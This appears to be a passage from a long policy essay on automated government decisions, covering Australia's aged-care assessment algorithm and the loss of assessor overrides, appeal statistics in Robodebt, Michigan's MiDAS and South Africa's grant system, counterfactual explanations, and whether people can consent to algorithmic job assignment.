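The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), internal papers that it released under freedom of information law, describes a funding algorithm with three layers. The first covers what the applicant can do for herself, the second how far her current help meets her needs, and the third "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than that of others with similar scores. The third layer consists of regression equations that estimate how much each factor should add. Federal rules set out the first two layers but not these equations.

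The best way to build such a tool would be to assess many older people, record the care they receive and check whether it gives good results for people with different needs. The Hindustan Times article says there is no public evidence that the government did this. Instead, experts estimated people's support needs from their answers. At best, the algorithm reproduces expert judgement more consistently than individual experts would. The article warns that the algorithm may also award systematically less support than they would.

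### How assessors lost the override

The government piloted the IAT for three months from April 2023, completing 22,002 assessments. The department then asked Taylor Fry, an actuarial consultancy, whether the data were good enough to build a funding classification. Taylor Fry mainly considered a classification that would operate alongside human funding decisions, and advised running it for a period before it affected anyone's funding. Its brief did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

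The data was also sparse in places. The questionnaires on incontinence and depression each appeared in fewer than 3 per cent of the assessments, or about 660, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them to. This may matter because critics think the algorithm underestimates cognitive needs, among others.

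Officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The government published that budget in May 2024, about eighteen months before the programme began. HelloCare (2026) reports, however, that assessors expected to be able to apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results.

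On 31 October 2025, the day before the launch, the department announced a new edition of the assessors' manual. It still allowed assessors to override the software to recommend residential care or short-term help such as end-of-life care, but no longer allowed them to move someone between levels of ongoing home support, such as from level 3 to level 4. The software still had an override function, which prompted users to give a reason, but the department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the new guidance with the assessors' employers.

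Those overrides could have been useful evidence of faults in the algorithm. If forty assessors tried to raise the level for people with the same illness, the algorithm would probably be at fault. In its papers, the department promises to monitor the algorithm's results, but it treats unauthorised overrides as a matter of compliance.

The papers include a prepared answer for staff asking how the algorithm would get the right result without their clinical judgement. It says the algorithm is built on more than 22,000 assessments, and that assessors still use their judgement when they fill in the IAT. A large sample makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot show that a funding level is enough for someone to live safely at home. Taylor Fry's review of that sample had left open whether the system could replace people.

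The department also relied on the law, saying that the rules, which define the criteria for each level, do not allow assessors to choose a different level. This explains why assessors have to follow the rules, but the government designed those rules itself. A separate person, the assessment delegate, still formally approves each level. The delegate has no authority to change the result, so this approval would not count as human involvement under the European guidelines of 2018.

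### Nearly a thousand requests for review

Anyone who disagrees with their level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that there have been 989 requests since the launch, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. If the 989 requests run to early June, they cover about seven months. David Batt, an opposition member of parliament, says in his statement *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* that they came in five. The monthly rate therefore rose about tenfold if the period was seven months, or about fourteenfold if it was five.

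More people objected, but that does not prove the software made more mistakes than assessors used to, because a new programme and months of bad publicity could also have prompted more requests. By early June the department had finalised 606 requests.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
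| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Unexplained | 65 | 11% |

The four outcomes that Liao lists add up to 541 requests, and the article does not explain the other 65. The department changed 59 per cent of the 224 requests that it either affirmed or changed. If it also affirmed or changed all of the missing 65, the share it changed could be anywhere from 46 to 68 per cent.

Even the lowest of these figures is high, but people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). At that pace, they would have completed about 117,000 in the seven months after the launch. On that estimate, fewer than one person in 100 asked for a review, and the department changed about one result in 900. Nearly all the other results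 may have been right, or thousands of people may have accepted a wrong level because they could not tell how the software had reached it.

### A repair, a bill and a promise

The IAT repeatedly failed to recognise how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help, although the illness can take away a person's ability to walk or swallow within months. On 3 June the government created a separate priority pathway for them. Defenders of the tool could fairly say that this fixed the fault for everyone with the disease at once, but the fix took seven months and does not help people with other illnesses that progress just as fast.

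In June the government also let delegates return an assessment to the assessor if they spotted an error. This helps applicants whose answers are wrong, but not those whose level is too low even though their answers are right.

Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, wanted to go further. Her bill would let qualified assessors vary the software's result, require decision letters to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since the launch a right to a new assessment. By 2 July the Senate had passed it, with only Labor, the governing party, voting against (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). It still needed to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. It had evidently not become law by November, since a Senate committee was then still calling for such a change.

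Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said the bill would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and make people wait around five months for care. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated, and the cost does look hard to explain. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 390,000 people were on ongoing packages at the end of June. Moving up one level adds an average of about $9,600 a year to a package. If Rae meant the cost over four years, the usual period for Australian budget estimates, assessors would have to move 40 to 73 per cent of those people up one level to reach that cost.

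Yet Rae also said his alternative would probably apply only to a "small number of people" whose needs the tool does not capture well. Under it, delegates could refer a case to the head of the department, who would have discretion to change the decision. Rae's two statements are compatible if he expects assessors to overrule a sound tool far too often, as managers apparently did with the hiring test, but he has not published evidence that they would.

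### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who handles complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation of the IAT in April 2026. His report, published on 26 October, concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Orange City Life quotes him as saying that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system is fair and consistent. He also wrote that the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it had created, and might still not understand them.

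Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" because public information did not adequately explain how it turned answers into results. In October 2025 an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are reasonable, because an analyst who has the regression equations can follow them, but outsiders did not have them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the launch, and Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce results.

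The department defended its preparation by citing the 22,000 pilot assessments and the more than 200,000 completed in 2024–25. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He found that the government had given the impression that the trials and consultations concerned the current model, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*.

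The department also defended the system on the grounds that funding is limited and that standardised decisions share it out consistently and equitably. This is the argument from noise, and it has some force, because the software gives two applicants with the same answers the same level. But it doesn't remove differences in how assessors record those answers. If one assessor would record that a woman can shower alone and another that she needs help, her level can still depend on who assesses her.

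Anderson's findings suggest the earlier variation could be large. The department had not made sure that assessment organisations met the quality-control terms of their contracts, nor had it checked that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications. Banning overrides may make the answers less reliable. An assessor who cannot openly raise a level may be tempted to choose answers that raise it, much as some Polish counsellors steered their clients' profiles.

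The report does not show how often the tool errs. Orange City Life says that many outcomes were inappropriate, but EconoTimes reports that Anderson did not check whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound or estimate how many were wrong. His report included individual complaints, such as one from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile : en Australie, un algorithme fixe les droits des seniors* describes this case and rightly warns that it does not replace statistics.

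Nobody therefore knows whether assessors' overrides would correct more errors than they introduced. Assessors have an advantage over many reviewers in studies of human oversight because they have spoken to applicants at length and may have seen their homes. They would probably notice that someone with motor neurone disease cannot wait ten months, but it is much less certain that they can reliably tell a level 4 from a level 5.

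One of Anderson's ten recommendations was a law allowing delegates to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The second condition seems too broad. More care is in almost every applicant's interests, so a delegate could use it to raise nearly anyone's level, which would make the minister's fears about cost more plausible. A law limited to clinically inappropriate results would give delegates a standard they could apply and others could check.

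### What happens in 2027

The department merely noted this recommendation and pointed to the narrower referral process Rae had promised. The government announced that process, which is for exceptional circumstances, on 16 October and expects it to begin in January 2027. Anderson doubted it would be enough. If delegates referred one assessment in a hundred, the department would receive about 2,000 cases a year at the 2024–25 rate of assessments. A small central team could handle that many, and its decisions would probably vary less than those of assessors across the country. But the team would mostly rely on files, whereas the assessors would have met the people concerned.

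The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps older people dispute decisions, called the plan "a sensible approach". It also wanted independent advocates to take part and the government to clarify how people could appeal.

In November the Senate committee examining Support at Home issued an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention during assessment. Its senators argued that the algorithms frequently underestimate people's needs. They had heard testimony supporting this but apparently had no measured error rate. Labor's senators reserved their comments for the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027. Yesil (2026) adds in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that an override alone would not fix the software's faults.

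More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June. If the total budget is fixed, giving one person a higher level can make someone else wait longer, which is a good reason to worry about generous assessors. This may have mattered less last year. According to a member of parliament cited by Head Topics, the government spent 1.4 billion dollars less than planned, and Rae blamed a shortage of capacity among care providers.

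The government has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The review could measure the missing error rate by having qualified clinicians reassess a random sample of applicants without seeing the software's result. About 865 people would be enough to estimate an error rate of around 10 per cent to within two percentage points. The clinicians would also need to record the level each assessor would have chosen, to test the override as well as the software.

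### Disability budgets and jobseeker payments

The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians, is planning a similar change. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes planning tools that will generate a person's budget after a needs assessment, and staff will reportedly be unable to amend it. The change had apparently not yet happened in August 2026, when Weisenberger (2026) warned in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target* that removing people from the process would damage lives.

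A computed budget can be any amount, so it could suit someone with unusual needs better than a choice of eight levels, but its errors could also be much larger. If the change has not yet taken effect, the government can still follow Taylor Fry's advice about aged care. The software could calculate budgets for a year while planners continued to set them, and independent assessors could investigate a sample of the cases where the amounts differed.

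The Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia's system for penalising jobseekers, went wrong in a different way. It monitors whether people on income support attend appointments and look for work. A change in the law required officials to use discretion before cancelling a payment under one of its provisions, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports 964 such cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024.

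Anderson also investigated this system and found the cancellations unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments*. He could reach that conclusion by comparing the agencies' actions with the statute's requirements, without deciding whether any particular jobseeker deserved to lose her payment. His report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, quotes the Royal Commission on Robodebt, which considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm the Robodebt scheme caused.

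An older person whose assessment answers are accurate but whose funding level is too low has a harder case to make. The IAT applies the rules as written, so she cannot argue that someone misapplied them. Like Ana, she has to argue that the rules themselves are wrong.

Aged care assessors had an override function but no authority to use it for home support. Ruston's bill would give them that authority. The jobseekers' officials had discretion, but their software did not allow for it. The 964 cancellations are a good reason to check, on the day any such law takes effect, that the aged care software lets assessors use their new authority.

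## Whether explanations and appeals put wrong decisions right

When officials are not allowed to change a result, the person affected has to get it corrected herself. Few of the older Australians assessed for home care have tried. Anyone who does try needs to know why the decision went against her, and needs someone who will consider her response and can act on it.

### The nearest record that would have passed

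Computer scientists usually supply the reason as a counterfactual explanation. Call the person's record x, which might list her income, savings and household size, and call the system's decision f(x). Software searches for another record, x′, that is as close as possible to hers but leads to a different decision:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the counterfactual method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). It compares a person's record, x, with a similar record, x′, that would have led to a different decision. The function d measures the distance between the two records, and the explanation is whatever differs between them. Huang and Grote note that the method needs few resources and works with any model, because nobody has to examine the model's inner workings. Their example is a loan that the applicant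 would have received if his income had been $5,000 higher.

An explanation that tells an applicant the smallest change that would reverse a refusal depends on how the designers measure the size of a change. Suppose an agency pays rent support to anyone whose monthly income plus a tenth of his savings is at most 1,000. A man with an income of 900 and savings of 2,000 has a total of 1,100, so the agency refuses him. He would qualify with 100 less income or 1,000 less in savings. If the designers treat every unit of money alike, the income change is smaller. But designers often divide each change by the amount that item typically varies between applicants. If incomes typically vary by 300 and savings by 5,000, the income change counts as 0.33 and the savings change as 0.2, so the savings change is smaller. Whether the agency tells him to earn less or to spend some of his savings therefore depends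 on a design choice he doesn't know about.

Designers also tend to leave features that people cannot change, such as age, out of explanations. This makes sense for someone planning a new application, who cannot use advice to be younger. But if the software would have accepted a rejected applicant had he been ten years younger, leaving out his age hides strong evidence of discrimination.

### Money for a funeral

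South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about 23 US dollars, to adults under 60 who cannot support themselves. The social security agency, SASSA, checks applicants' bank accounts and refuses anyone who received more than R624 that month. Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, found that the check counts every deposit as income, whatever the money was for.

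Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, had received the grant since 2021. In January 2023 SASSA told her that the bank check had found additional income, and the agency stopped paying her. Daily Maverick's *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (2026) quotes her testimony that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

A counterfactual explanation for Sibya would be, "If your deposits had been R376 lower, you would have qualified." This is accurate but almost useless as advice, because the deposit will not recur and she would probably pass the next month's check anyway. It also counts the R1,000 as income, which is what she disputes.

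*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* gives a formal account of the difference between changing one's situation and disputing a decision. Let y be 1 if the person really has the property the decision-maker cares about, such as being unable to support herself, and 0 if she does not. The decision-maker cannot observe y, so it estimates a probability from her record and approves her if the probability exceeds a threshold, τ. Three decisions can then differ:

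| Decision | Approve if |
|---|---|
| The right one | y = 1 |
| The one her true record supports | P(y = 1, given x) > τ |
| The one she actually gets | p̂(x̃) > τ |

Here x̃ is the record on file, which may contain mistakes, and p̂ is the model's estimate, which may be poor. Someone who wants to change her situation accepts the decision and alters her record, while someone who disputes the decision has to show that it differs from one of the other two decisions.

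SASSA's rule uses a fixed limit and does not estimate a probability, but the distinction still applies. Sibya's record was correct, because the bank did receive R1,000. A deposit that large suggests an income, so her record may even support the refusal. The refusal was wrong because of a fact missing from her record. The paper calls this overruling evidence, and an undertaker's invoice would have supplied it.

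The paper identifies two other grounds for reversing a decision. The first is an error in the record that changes the result. The second is that another model fits the past data equally well but gives a different result. If that model would have approved an applicant, the lender cannot claim that the data required a refusal. This second ground seems too generous. Near any threshold, some plausible model will give a different result, so a lender that reversed every such refusal would in effect lower its threshold.

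Counterfactual explanations give a person weaker grounds than any of these. Suppose an applicant with R630 in deposits learns that R624 would have been acceptable. She may reasonably think that a difference of R6 cannot separate people who need help from people who don't. According to the paper, a conflict of this kind shows at most that the system has misjudged somebody with a similar record, possibly the applicant with R624 rather than her.

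### A right to test the system

Huang and Grote suggest letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times. *Beyond Explanation* proposes something similar as a legal right, available before any lawsuit. A person could submit changed versions of her record and see whether the result changes, without the owner disclosing how the model works. Where the stakes or risks are high, a licensed representative would run the tests for her.

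Sibya could have entered her record without the burial money and seen an approval. That would prove she lost the grant because of this one deposit, but she would still need someone with the power to decide that it wasn't income.

*Beyond Explanation* supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries, sorted by how much evidence the people bringing them could obtain.

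| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among decided cases, people with some evidence won 93 per cent and people with none won 9 per cent. All six losses with full access were claims against online platforms, which American law largely protects from liability, so evidence does not help where the law gives people no grounds to win.

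The paper says that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and it does not claim that evidence causes success. The coding adds another problem. A single researcher classified the cases and counted borderline claims as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable allegations, such as "the system penalizes applicants over 50" rather than "the system is biased." Plaintiffs who could do this probably had stronger cases anyway.

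The iTutorGroup case shows how evidence about other people can help. The American employment regulator won a $365,000 settlement from the company, whose hiring software had filtered out applicants over 55. A rejected applicant of 60 could not have found that pattern in her own file, however well the company explained its decision.

### What experiments have measured

Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge an algorithm's loan decisions. They varied whether applicants got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether applicants could contest the result. Explanations improved ratings of how fairly the lender had informed the applicant, and the chance to contest improved ratings of how fair the procedure was. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating.

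*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several ways of appealing against Facebook's moderation decisions. None of them made participants think the process was fairer than having no appeal.

Both experiments measured opinions, which an agency could improve without correcting any wrong decisions. Experiments on whether explanations help people spot errors are less encouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI system on tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The apartment-price experiment described earlier was similarly discouraging.

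Those participants were advising on other people's cases or hypothetical ones. A claimant knows things about her own life that they could not, and she has a strong reason to look for mistakes. A better experiment would give people invented claims containing known errors, vary the explanation at random and pay participants for each error they got a reviewer to correct. It would also need to include some correctly refused claims, to check that the explanations did not simply encourage everyone to complain.

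### Following 1,000 wrong refusals

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 100 of them appeal and 80 win, 920 wrong refusals stand. The share of wrong refusals that appeals correct is:

a × s

Here a is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and s is the share of those who win. In the example, appeals correct 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent, of wrong refusals. A tribunal that never made a mistake would help only 20 more people, whereas persuading another 100 to appeal would help 80 more at the present success rate. To correct half of the wrong refusals at that rate, five in every eight wrongly refused people would have to appeal.

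These figures are close to the real ones for Medicare Advantage. The plans are private insurance, cover more than half of the people on Medicare, the American health programme mainly for over-65s, and often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers wholly or partly denied about 4.1 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers changed their decision in about 81 per cent of those appeals. Appeals therefore changed about 9 per cent of the denials, and roughly 3.7 million stood. Software did not make all of these denials, but the same calculation applies to decisions made by people.

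We cannot infer from the success rate of appeals that four in five of all denials were wrong, because people choose whether to appeal. Two invented agencies with perfectly accurate tribunals illustrate why.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal and win | 100 | 100 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal and lose | 25 | 25 |
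| Success rate on appeal | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 900 | 4,900 |

Agency B is five times as likely to refuse someone wrongly, yet the two agencies would publish identical appeal statistics. Even if every Medicare Advantage appeal reached the right result, between 9 and 98 per cent of the denials could have been wrong. An insurer may also change its decision because a doctor has sent a document missing from the original request. The patient should then get the treatment, but the first decision may have been reasonable given the documents the insurer had.

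A low success rate is just as hard to interpret. New Zealand's benefits review committees changed 294 of the 1,716 decisions they reviewed in the year to June 2025, or 17 per cent (Ministry of Social Development, 2025). The ministry may make fewer mistakes than American insurers do, more people with weak cases may ask for a review, or the committees may be reluctant to disagree with the ministry because each includes two of its officials. To choose between these explanations, someone would have to reassess a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody challenged.

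Some organisations profit when wrong refusals stand. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, describes WISeR, a programme that began using AI to screen certain Medicare services in six states in January 2026. The government pays the programme's contractors out of the savings from their denials. If only one in ten wrongly refused patients appeals, a contractor has little financial reason to correct the other nine refusals.

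### Robodebt and the tribunal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, averaged people's income over the year. In the earlier example, it wrongly assigned a woman $1,000 of income for each of the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the government would demand $6,500 from her, although she owed nothing. To disprove a debt, people sometimes needed payslips that were several years old, and if they did not respond, the debt stood.

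People who challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could win. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, decided that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions, but it chose not to. Rulings at Carney's level stayed private and did not bind the department in other cases, so it could accept a loss in one case and keep sending the same demands to other people.

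This was profitable for the department. If it raised 1,000 false debts of $2,000 each and lost 80 on appeal, it would give up $160,000 and could still collect $1.84 million from people who never appealed. The department's lawyers learned from the losses that averaging was probably unlawful, but the losses did not oblige anyone to stop using it.

Lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid then went to the Federal Court, whose rulings the department would have to follow. After Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. It also cancelled nearly all of Deanna Amato's debt and repaid her, but her case continued because she claimed interest on the tax refund it had taken. In November 2019, 32 months after Carney's decision, the government conceded that Amato's debt had no valid basis and stopped raising debts from averaging alone.

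A class action covered most of the people who had never appealed. A Federal Court judge approved its settlement in June 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government agreed to pay $112 million in compensation on top of refunds, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million.

A deadline for correcting everyone else's case, like the one suggested for Eva's care agency, could have forced the department to defend averaging in public in 2017 or give it up.

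### Michigan's missing notices

Michigan began using MiDAS, a program that searched unemployment claims for fraud, in October 2013. Much as Robodebt did, it could wrongly spread the earnings an employer reported for a quarter evenly across the weeks. The state sent suspects a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and gave them ten days to reply. If they missed the deadline, the program could record them as having committed fraud. The state could then demand the disputed benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

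People had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only when money disappeared from their pay. The right to a fair hearing doesn't help someone who learns of it a year after the deadline. When claimants sued for compensation, Michigan argued that they were too late for that as well, because the time limit for suing had started with the notices. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that it started when the state took their money.

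According to The Contrarian, an audit found that 93 per cent of the fraud flags raised by Michigan's program were wrong, and the state paid $20 million. The audit is much better evidence of error than a success rate on appeal, because reviewers re-examined accusations that people had never challenged. The 93 per cent figure covers only fraud accusations, not all unemployment claims.

### The South African grant in court

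South African applicants could at least find out that SASSA had refused them. They could appeal to a tribunal whose members came from outside the agency, but the regulations barred any evidence not included in the original application. The application form had no place for an undertaker's invoice, the one document that mattered in Sibya's case, so Sibya could not have shown it to the tribunal.

The Graaff-Reinet Advertiser (2024) reported the government's figure that about 2 per cent of roughly 10 million appeals had succeeded. It also reported about 112,000 successful appeals in a year, which would be nearer 1 per cent if all the appeals were from that year. In The Citizen, the government's director of appeals credited better data checks and said that most appellants now realised that appealing "may not yield positive results".

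The tribunal's results are poor evidence that most of the refusals were correct, though he could be right. According to Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?*, the tribunal examines SASSA's records, bank checks and income databases, so it mostly repeats the original test. A 2021 study cited in the High Court estimated that outdated government databases led to the refusal of 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, which may have been almost all refusals at the time. The rules have since changed, so the estimate may not apply to later years, but both sides in the case accepted that the databases were unreliable.

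The tribunal also fell behind. It had decided only 14 per cent of the 3.6 million appeals received from late June 2022, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly, a site that follows South Africa's parliament. Each appeal concerns a single month. According to Briefly News, an applicant whom SASSA refuses for six months must appeal six times and may wait up to 90 days for each answer. An applicant who loses an appeal would next have to go to the High Court to dispute a payment of R370.

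The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to that court on behalf of everyone affected, and presented Sibya's testimony and 78 other testimonies. The government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow, but argued that a wider one would correct any wrongful exclusions. It defended the bank check as the most reliable way to keep fraud and error out of a programme of this size.

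Twala ruled against the government on 23 January 2025, finding that the regulations on database and bank checks, the ban on new evidence and the requirement to apply online were unconstitutional. He said wider appeals would not be a sufficient remedy, because people in need would wait too long for them. But he allowed SASSA to keep asking applicants about gifts and other help, as long as it did not treat every answer as income.

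Twala's definition of income covers only regular money from work, business or investments, plus other financial support that is regular and that the recipient has a legal right to. It excludes burial money, and also R2,000 a month from a brother who has no duty to pay it. Sibya's case did not require a definition this narrow. Twala reasoned that a relative's help does not relieve the state of its duty. The government warned that a narrower definition could cost up to R60 billion a year, compared with the grant's whole budget of R33.6 billion for 2024–25. Twala considered the estimate speculative, but the disagreement was clearly about whom the grant is for as well as about errors in bank data.

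He also concluded that the government was using the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but budgeted for about 10.5 million. If he was right, a better appeals process would have defeated that purpose, which may explain why the government had not provided one.

The agency could afford to hear appeals properly. Spending five minutes on each of 10 million appeals would take about 460 officials a full year. It would be cheaper to ask an applicant about an unusual deposit before refusing her, then check a random sample of the answers for fraud.

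The ruling has changed little so far because the government's appeal suspended it. SASSA hired six banks to carry out means tests until July 2027. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the applicants cited a 33 per cent error rate in the databases and the rejection of 99 per cent of appeals as signs of systemic failure. The court had not given judgment by 25 November, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028.

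### What made a difference

| | Considered evidence missing from the original record | Could reject the method | Corrected cases nobody had appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt: tribunal | Yes | Only in the case before it | No |
| Robodebt: Federal Court | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a class action |
| MiDAS: state review and lawsuits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa: grant tribunal | No | No | No |
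| South Africa: High Court | Yes | Yes | Not while the appeal is pending |

People with a good case could win only if someone would look at new evidence. Australians who brought old payslips to the tribunal had a real chance, whereas a South African with an invoice had almost none. But each ruling by the Australian tribunal helped only one person, so hundreds of thousands of false debts remained. Large numbers of wrong decisions were corrected only after a challenge addressed the method used to make them and the government had to reopen other people's cases.

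Explanations mattered less than the literature on them suggests. Sibya knew why SASSA had stopped her grant, but that knowledge was useless under the tribunal's rules. In Michigan, a plain letter sent to the right address would have helped more than any explanation of how the program worked.

Who brought the case also mattered. The lawyers challenging Robodebt needed a client whose claim the department could not end by paying her, and they used a claim for interest to keep Amato's case going. The South African organisations sued in the public interest, so SASSA could not have ended their case by restoring Sibya's grant. Laws that let organisations bring such challenges probably help most claimants more than a longer explanation in the refusal letter would.

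Even a successful challenge can come too late. Indiana's automated system cut off benefits to Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died, The Contrarian reports. Continuing her benefits until the appeal hearing would have protected her. People who win their appeals may also not be paid. In South Africa, between 10 and 15 per cent of approved applicants went unpaid each month. At that rate, about ten of the 80 people who won their appeals in the earlier example would still be waiting for their money.

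Sibya lost her grant in January 2023, and nearly four years later South Africa's courts have not finally decided whether money for a mother's burial counts as income.

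## Whether people can consent to being assigned

Consent lets people turn down an assignment before it is made, whereas an appeal like Sibya's comes after the decision. The planner never asked Ana whether she was willing to be a nurse. If she had freely agreed, that might have answered her complaint that its objective left out her wishes.

### What a signature can prove

Consent is normally valid only if a person knows what she is agreeing to, understands it, has a real alternative and can later change her mind. Suppose the planner asks Ana to sign a letter saying that software will choose her job to maximise total output and will give her wishes no weight. Anyone who does not sign will get neither a job nor a benefit. Ana understands the letter and signs because she would rather take any job than go hungry. This would not normally count as valid consent, because she has no real alternative.

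Surgeons rightly accept consent from a patient who will die without an operation, even though she has no attractive alternative either. But the surgeon did not cause the illness and will not punish her for refusing, whereas the planner chose the penalty Ana would face if she refused. Ana's agreement would mean much more if she could refuse and still receive an ordinary unemployment benefit while she looked for work elsewhere. A central allocator could pay the benefit, but she would have no other employer to turn to, because the allocator controls all the jobs.

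The GDPR applies a similar test to personal data. Under its preamble, a person's consent is not free if she cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment, and it is doubtful if she gives it to a public authority with much more power than she has.

The power to withdraw matters because Ana can't know whether she can bear nursing until she does it. Her patients also need some protection if she leaves, but a notice period of a month or two would provide it without binding her for years.

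### Data, procedure and result

Ana might let the planner use her exam results but object to software ranking her by them, or accept the ranking but object to the job she is assigned. Her consent to the use of her data therefore does not imply consent to the procedure or the result. If she later withdraws her consent, she can leave the job, but deleting her records does not remove their effect on any model the planner has already trained on them.

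People who agree to a procedure usually have to accept its result, as anyone who buys a raffle ticket does. But this holds only if they know what the possible results are. If Ana thought the software would choose among three office jobs, she did not agree to nursing. She would have agreed to any job it picked from a list of all the jobs she had said she would accept.

### Whether justice can direct people's work

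The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) recognises everyone's right to "the opportunity to gain his living by work which he freely chooses or accepts". The words "or accepts" allow for some assignment. An agency could suggest a driving job to someone who had never considered driving, and she could freely accept it. Ana could not freely accept the planner's terms, because refusing them would have left her with nothing.

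Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person is part author of their own life, and needs an adequate range of options as well as freedom from coercion. One of his examples is a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive, but who can decide little more than when to eat and sleep. John Rawls counted free choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities, among the goods that every citizen needs. Lang writes in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection* (2016) that Rawls tended to leave this freedom out of his lists of basic liberties but valued it as a route to self-realisation.

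G. A. Cohen, a socialist critic of Rawls, imagined a woman who could be either a doctor or a gardener. In Lang's version, Sarah lives in an equal society where everyone earns £20,000 a year. She would most like to be a doctor on £50,000, then a gardener on £20,000, and last a doctor on £20,000. She would do far more good as a doctor. If society pays everyone equally and lets her choose, she gardens and patients lose out. If it pays her £50,000, patients get a doctor but society gives up equality. If it forces her to be a doctor on £20,000, it helps patients and preserves equality but takes away her choice.

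Cohen answered that Sarah ought to work as a doctor for £20,000, but that the state should not force her. He thought she acts freely if she does it out of conviction. The blog post *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe* (2009) compares this to helping an old lady across the road, which nobody experiences as a loss of freedom if they believe they should do it. Casal (2013), in *Occupational Choice and the Egalitarian Ethos*, replies that Cohen's proposal threatens people's autonomy in choosing work even if the law leaves them free. Lang adds that conviction cannot be enough for freedom, because a kidnap victim who comes to believe she should stay with her captors is still a captive. A planner could exploit Cohen's position by teaching workers that good citizens take whatever job the software suggests.

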